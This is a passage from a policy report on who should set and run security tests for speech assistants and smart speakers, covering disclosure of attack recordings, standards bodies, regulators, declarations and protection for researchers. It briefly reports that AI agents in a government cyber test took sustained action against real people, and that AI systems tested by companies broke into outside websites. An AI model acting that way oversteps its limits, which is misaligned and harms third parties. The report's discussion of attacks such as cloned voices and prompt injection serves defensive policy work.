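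Small makers have a stronger complaint, because for a company that sells 2,000 speakers, the same bill comes to €25 each, which could drive it out of the market. A looser limit for small companies would leave their customers less safe, so it would be better to reduce the work of testing. A small maker could leave out voice unlocking, or use the typed PIN and qualify for the shorter test. Laboratories could also share recordings and test software, so that each manufacturer doesn't have to pay for new ones.

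### Will publishing the results help criminals?

An attack might take an expert two weeks to develop, but once it is published, a teenager may be able to play it from a phone, so the report itself could make a product unsafe. If the laboratory keeps the attack secret, though, nobody outside can check the result, and other makers don't learn that they may have the same flaw.

A report in two parts would avoid most of the harm from disclosing attacks. The public part would give the type of attack, its score, the test conditions and the success rate. The restricted part, with the recordings and the steps, would go to the maker and to other approved laboratories. The laboratory could publish more once the maker has fixed the flaw and the laboratory has checked that the same recordings don't work on competitors' speakers.

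Ling and colleagues withheld their signal-generating code, notified the affected companies before publication, and released saved outputs from which others can recalculate the reported figures. Recalculating can reveal arithmetic mistakes but not whether the attack works on a different speaker, so at least one other laboratory also needs the restricted files.

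## Who should set the requirements, and how can regulators and industry share the work?

Someone has to decide how much risk from a speech assistant is acceptable, write the test, run it and act when a product fails. Different organisations can do these jobs. People who answer to the public should decide how many burglaries or refused requests to tolerate, because that is a political choice, while engineers should decide technical details such as how far to put the loudspeaker from the microphone. The main danger is that manufacturers end up making both kinds of decision because nobody else makes them in time.

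### Five candidates

| Candidate | Knowledge of speech attacks | Speed | Independence from makers | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal standards bodies | Depends on which experts join | Years | Partial, since makers help write the text | Indirect, when a law relies on the standard |
| Government institutes | Strong on AI models in general | Weeks to months | High | Usually none |
| Company consortia | High | Potentially fast | Low | None |
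| Private certifiers and insurers | Varies | Can update quarterly | Partial, since makers pay them | Only by contract |
| Regulators | Usually limited | Slow to write rules | High | Full |

Formal standards bodies work by consensus, which takes time. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith points out that the revision of Europe's cement standard has been under way for over a decade. A similar delay could leave a test for speech assistants out of date, since one written ten years ago would predate DolphinAttack.

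Critics also object to who writes the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complains in *Bias baked in* (2025) that legislators left the details of the EU's AI Act to standards bodies. A complainant to the European Ombudsman argued that a few companies dominate the work and that the public should know who employs the experts.

ETSI has been more open than that with its drafts for the Cyber Resilience Act. In *How to comment on the draft standards?*, it invited anyone to comment on interim versions and promised to publish its response to each comment. But ETSI acts only on comments that propose exact wording, and since 16 April 2026 people have had to go through their national standards body to influence the first edition. A parent who notices that the family's speaker obeys strangers would have little influence without knowing how to draft a clause.

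Government institutes are faster and don't depend on makers for money, but they may depend on them for access to models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before companies released their models. But AISI can't compel companies to share models. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models under voluntary agreements. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research, reports that the agreements CAISI signed in May cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.

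Access matters less for finished speech assistants, because any institute can buy a smart speaker and play sounds at it. The institute would need the maker's help mainly to learn how the defences work, so that it could design adaptive attacks.

Public testers can also make mistakes. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AI agents took sustained action against real people during one of its cyber tests. AISI paused its riskiest tests, then resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring. The risks of a speech test are smaller, but sound leaking through a laboratory's walls could still activate speakers next door.

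Companies know their own products best. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reported in September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed creating a standards body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they would model the body on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises US stockbrokers. FINRA has power over brokers because US law generally requires them to join. A voluntary body would not have that power over its members, or over companies that stay out. Apple and Amazon, which make Siri and Alexa, are not among the three companies in the reported talks. Meta's chief executive reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

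Private certifiers could have more authority if governments gave companies a reason to use them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise and oversee private certifiers. AI companies that chose certification would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The certified maker of a speech assistant would be protected if a user jailbroke it to get dangerous instructions. The maker probably wouldn't be protected if a burglar played a cloned voice to the assistant, since the burglar is not the customer, so it would still have a reason to prevent that attack.

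Regulators are the only body on the list that can order a recall, but they may lack technical staff or independence from politicians. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. Political control seems less of a concern for smart speakers than for the most powerful AI models, because governments have less at stake in whether a particular speaker passes a test.

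### What do industry schemes test now?

AIUC-1, the private standard for AI agents, comes closest to covering speech. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices and voice agents, says it has 51 requirements in six areas of risk. The company's own agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories and can now be insured. Some of the tests involved prompt injection.

That is a large number of tests, but ElevenLabs doesn't say whether the testers played the attacks as sound. If they typed them, the result doesn't cover ultrasonic commands or altered recordings. Two certified voice agents may also have faced quite different attacks, because AIUC-1 leaves the details to the auditor and the company. A buyer should ask how many attacks the auditor played aloud.

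ElevenLabs is also a "Technical Contributor" to AIUC-1, so it helped develop the standard under which it was certified. That is a good reason for someone else to set the pass marks, even though the company discloses its role and a standard for voice agents needs advice from people who build them.

Other industry groups have different priorities. The Frontier Model Forum represents developers of the most capable models. Its executive director's testimony to Congress, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), introduces its subject as the effect of such models on US cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Protecting smart speakers from deception is a separate problem. The AI benchmark developer MLCommons, the software security foundation OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI could each bring companies together to agree on a shared speech test.

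PYMNTS's *AI Standards Push Can Borrow From the Payments Playbook* (2026) argues that standards become useful when people convert broad objectives into technical requirements, common tests and evidence. "Resists prompt injection" is a broad objective, and a common test for it would have to specify the recordings, the distance and the number of tries.

### When makers write their own rules

In *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting*, published in Just Security in June 2026, the legal scholar Ignacio Cofone argues that AI companies increasingly set the standards by which others judge them. His argument starts with laws that require qualities such as robustness but leave the details to standards bodies. The bodies writing standards for the EU's AI Act missed their August 2025 deadline. A company that has to show compliance before a standard exists must decide for itself what the law means and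 document its decision. If its system later harms someone, courts and regulators have little else to compare the system with, so the company's interpretation can become the rule in practice.

Cofone's examples come from fields other than speech technology. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to look for benefit fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. No published standard set an acceptable error rate, so nothing outside the authority forced it to correct the problem early. In the US, the technical rules for judging whether hiring tests discriminate date from 1978, when the tests were on paper. Companies that use AI in hiring now fill the gaps in those rules themselves.

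Cofone proposes testing any rule by whether a regulator can use it to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. In ETSI's draft for home assistants, the limit of 1 false acceptance in 10,000 attempts passes this test because it is the same for every maker, but the rule on checking input fails because the maker decides which sounds count as acceptable.

The strongest reply is that makers know which filters the microphone uses and which model is running this week, and can examine failures that outsiders never see. Cofone accepts that the company is closest to the system, and adds that a company that writes its own interpretation risks having a court reject it. Rules written without makers can also be impractical. ETSI's draft, read literally, requires a smart speaker to authenticate people before it records them asking about the weather, a mistake that makers would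 probably notice.

This reply is a good reason to consult makers about methods, but not to let them choose the pass mark. Knowing how a microphone works doesn't make them better than anyone else at judging how many burglaries are acceptable. Outside testers can also get much of the makers' knowledge if makers have to share it. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that auditors in more established industries draw extensively on non-public information, which even the best outside assessments of AI lack.

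Cofone blames the gap on underfunded standards bodies, companies' interest in loose wording, and a shortage of people who understand both law and engineering. One proposed remedy is for lawyers and engineers to draft each provision together. An engineer who had worked on jailbreaks, for example, might have pointed out how poorly the Cyber Resilience Act's rule on unauthorised manipulation fits them.

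NIST's draft classification of attacks shows how a public body can use company expertise. The draft, by Vassilev and colleagues, has two authors from NIST and one each from Northeastern University, ElevenLabs and AISI. A company that makes synthetic voices, as ElevenLabs does, understands cloning well but has a commercial interest in how official documents describe it. NIST names every author's employer, which is what the complainant to the European Ombudsman wanted, and anyone can comment on the draft. The document sets no pass mark, so a company has less to gain by influencing it. If NIST wrote limits for voice products, it would need stricter rules about who could vote on them.

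### Starting with what already works

In *EFF to Lawmakers*, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, calls for AI security rules based on established best practice (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026). In November, *EFF’s AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) cited recent breaches as evidence. Large companies had tested AI systems on internet-connected machines without basic precautions, and the systems broke into outside websites, including the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face. The companies discovered most of these incidents long afterwards because they had monitored the tests poorly. McKinney and Python conclude that ordinary security measures would probably have prevented the break-ins.

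The same reasoning applies to much of a speech assistant. Limits on PIN guesses, narrow permissions and useful logs are familiar measures, and a regulator could require them without waiting for new research. But no long-established practice reliably distinguishes a planted instruction from a genuine request, so best practice can't replace new tests for that problem.

### Britain's plan for independent testers

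The UK government has tried to build a market of outside assessors before deciding what they should test. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies that offer AI assurance, which checks whether AI systems work as intended. Together they added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024. Independent firms are a relatively small part of this market, which also includes companies that assess their own systems.

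In the roadmap, DSIT promised a consortium to develop the profession, a skills framework, guidelines on what information assessors need, and an £11 million innovation fund. ICAEW, the accountants' professional body, reports that DSIT had found skills shortages and difficulty getting information from developers. DSIT considered three models for improving quality, one of which was to certify or register individual assessors, as some professions do.

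The consortium began work in June 2026 under BCS, the professional body for computing. Its members include the UK's accreditation service, its national standards body and the National Physical Laboratory (NPL). In its first year it is due to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information that assessors need. The list could matter most for speech, because assessors need to know how a defence works to properly adapt an attack to it.

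NPL has also set up a Centre for AI Measurement. It asked for evidence until 9 October on which testing problems to tackle first (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). As the national measurement institute, NPL specialises in uncertainty and in making results traceable to a common reference. A calibrated room for testing over-the-air attacks would suit that expertise, since two laboratories can't compare success rates if one uses a much louder loudspeaker.

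A year after the roadmap, the work was still mostly preparation. techUK's *One year on* (2026), an event notice from the technology trade association, lists what was missing in September, including an agreed skills framework and a professional body. The innovation fund was only just opening for applications. techUK also warns that without common benchmarks, people can't easily verify or compare assessors' claims. Britain also has not set a limit for how often a cloned voice may open a door, and qualifications and a code of ethics for assessors would not provide one.

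Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical uses, and that the accreditation service, UKAS, certify the firms that meet them. UKAS is already developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. That standard covers how a company manages AI, so a speech test would need its own accreditation.

### The law sets goals and standards give the detail

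The EU's arrangement for home assistants has a precedent in its rules for radio equipment, which includes wireless speakers. According to Smith, some of the cybersecurity rules for radio equipment initially had no harmonised standards, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan for expensive outside assessments. The EU postponed the rules by a year, to August 2025, and the Commission cited the standards, EN 18031, in January 2025.

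The Commission did not accept the engineers' standards in full because it considered part of them too weak. If a product lets its user go without a password, for example, following the standard creates no presumption that the product meets the legal requirement.

It could treat ETSI's home assistant standard the same way. Makers would get the presumption for passwords and updates, but not for resistance to deceptive sound. They would need an outside body to assess that part until ETSI added a proper test. This would be quicker than rejecting the whole standard and would give makers a strong reason to help finish the test.

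### The regulator runs or commissions the tests

Under a second arrangement, a public authority does the testing or pays a laboratory to do it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposes this for frontier AI. The regulator would set standards, test models and inspect companies' safety practices, and no new standard could be weaker than the one before. For speech assistants, this last rule should apply to the set of attacks tested, but not to every numerical limit. The regulator should be free to relax a limit if it led smart speakers to refuse too many of their owners' requests.

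Government testing depends heavily on staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a US proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate frontier models before release. CAISI couldn't block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement's strength would depend on CAISI's capacity. The institute adds that with only about five frontier companies, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new market of private assessors.

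Smart speakers have many more makers, so a regulator would do better to test a sample. Suppose 200 models go on sale each year and a full test costs €50,000, the illustrative price used earlier. Testing all 200 would cost €10 million, but testing 20 at random would cost €1 million. Every maker would know that each of its models had a 10% chance of being tested. The regulator could also test models that owners or researchers had complained about.

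### Makers declare and pay for false claims

The third arrangement leaves testing to makers and punishes those that mislead customers. It's cheap for the government and lets makers adopt new tests immediately. But it deters a maker from skipping a test only if

penalty > cost of the test / probability of being caught

If the test costs €50,000 and the regulator catches one cheat in ten, the penalty has to exceed €500,000 to deter cheating, or €5 million if the regulator relies on complaints and catches one in a hundred. The lower detection rate is more realistic for speech assistants, since victims may never learn that a hidden command opened their door. In the US, where the FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, the expected fine may be close to zero, although bad publicity can also hurt the company.

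A maker can also avoid false claims by making none, so the law would have to require a declaration in a fixed form, such as the success rate of attacks that play recorded or cloned voices from two metres away.

Many organisations write standards in advance for buildings and electrical products, which they would have little reason to do if punishment after the event worked well enough. Hovenkamp (2026) makes this argument in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, in reply to the view that existing law is enough, which the paper attributes to Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC. With a door lock, for example, preventing the burglary is clearly better than compensating the owner.

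The three arrangements can work together. A regulator could set the limits, ETSI could write the method, makers could run the test and declare the results, and the regulator could check a random sample. The sample would make false declarations riskier, and the declarations would spare the regulator from testing everything. They would still need to agree on several practical matters:

| | Law and standards | Regulator's tests | Declarations and penalties |
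|---|---|---|---|
| Attack recordings | Standard gives the method and laboratories make their own | Regulator keeps a shared library | Each maker keeps its own |
| Researchers who report flaws | Need protection from a separate law | Regulator can authorise their work | Need protection from a separate law |
| Laboratories | National body accredits them | Regulator appoints them | Optional |
| Results from abroad | Easy to accept if countries share a standard | Need agreements between regulators | Each country judges the maker's claim |

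### Who gets to see the attacks?

Under any of the three arrangements, someone has to hold the attack recordings and decide who may use them. A published standard is a poor place for them because anyone can read it. A regulator's library could restrict access to approved laboratories and affected makers. Makers have little reason to share attacks with competitors, so the third arrangement would probably need a legal duty to contribute.

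Keeping software flaws secret may not protect anyone for long. Guariglia testified for the EFF that different people often discover the same flaw independently, and that AI makes this more common (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). The US National Security Agency kept several flaws secret to exploit them, and hostile states and criminals later used them too. Guariglia concludes that governments should disclose flaws and help fix them.

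The argument is convincing for flaws that a maker can fix on its servers. It's weaker for an ultrasonic attack that exploits the microphone, because the maker may be unable to repair smart speakers already in people's homes. A sensible rule would give makers a fixed period to fix the flaw or switch off the affected function before anyone publishes a description of the attack, and would keep access to the recordings restricted after that.

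### Protecting people who report flaws

Independent researchers discovered many of the attacks on speech assistants, and they risk legal trouble when they test products without permission. In 2022, the US Justice Department said it would no longer bring charges under the main federal hacking law for "good faith" security research, as CyberScoop recounts. Companies can still sue. In July 2026, a US judge ordered the deletion of published research on attacking iPhones because of a trade-secret claim, according to *Policy Pulse*.

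It can also be unclear whether rules written for hacking cover AI, because a tester may be able to get a speaker to ignore its own rules without breaking into any system. SecurityBrief UK's *HackerOne launches safe harbour to protect AI testers* (2026) describes one attempt to fix this. HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, wrote terms under which companies authorise good-faith testing of their AI systems and offer researchers legal protection. The terms are voluntary, and companies with the most to hide are probably the least likely to adopt them.

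Legislators have so far done little to protect security researchers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten US state bills on frontier AI and found that none protects researchers who use AI in their work. Latvia has gone further with a draft law that would protect people who report flaws. According to *Policy Pulse*, a company that receives a report would have to fix the problem and notify the national cyber authority, and could not use restrictive terms to limit researchers' rights.

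However, the Latvian draft doesn't consider what the researcher intended. Two of its three conditions depend only on the effects of the research. Companies and courts can check those effects, but the conditions could be harsh on speech researchers, because sound spreads. Someone who tests a command on their own speaker and accidentally opens a neighbor's door might lose protection despite taking reasonable care.

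Legal protection for outside researchers matters most where makers assess their own products, because those researchers may be the only people checking the makers' declarations. A maker facing a large penalty for a false declaration also has a stronger reason to threaten researchers. A country that chooses declarations and penalties should therefore pass a law protecting researchers at the same time.

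### Laboratories and borders

A maker that sells in 30 countries won't want to pay for 30 tests. Common Criteria offers a partial model, since countries in its recognition arrangement accept each other's certificates at the lower levels of assurance. The UK consortium has to recommend how its professional standards should fit with those of the EU and the US, and OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for harmonised frameworks.

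Countries will find it easier to share measurements than pass-or-fail decisions. If an accredited laboratory in Lyon found that cloned voices opened a lock in 0.3% of attempts from two metres, a regulator in London could accept that figure and still apply a stricter limit. Shared software would help make the figures comparable, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free evaluation tool. Tests that play attacks aloud also require comparable rooms and loudspeakers.

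Language differences limit how far a regulator can rely on foreign test results. A smart speaker that resists planted instructions in French may follow them in English, and a voice check may work less well for some accents. A regulator that accepts a foreign certificate should still ask for a smaller test in the languages its residents speak at home.
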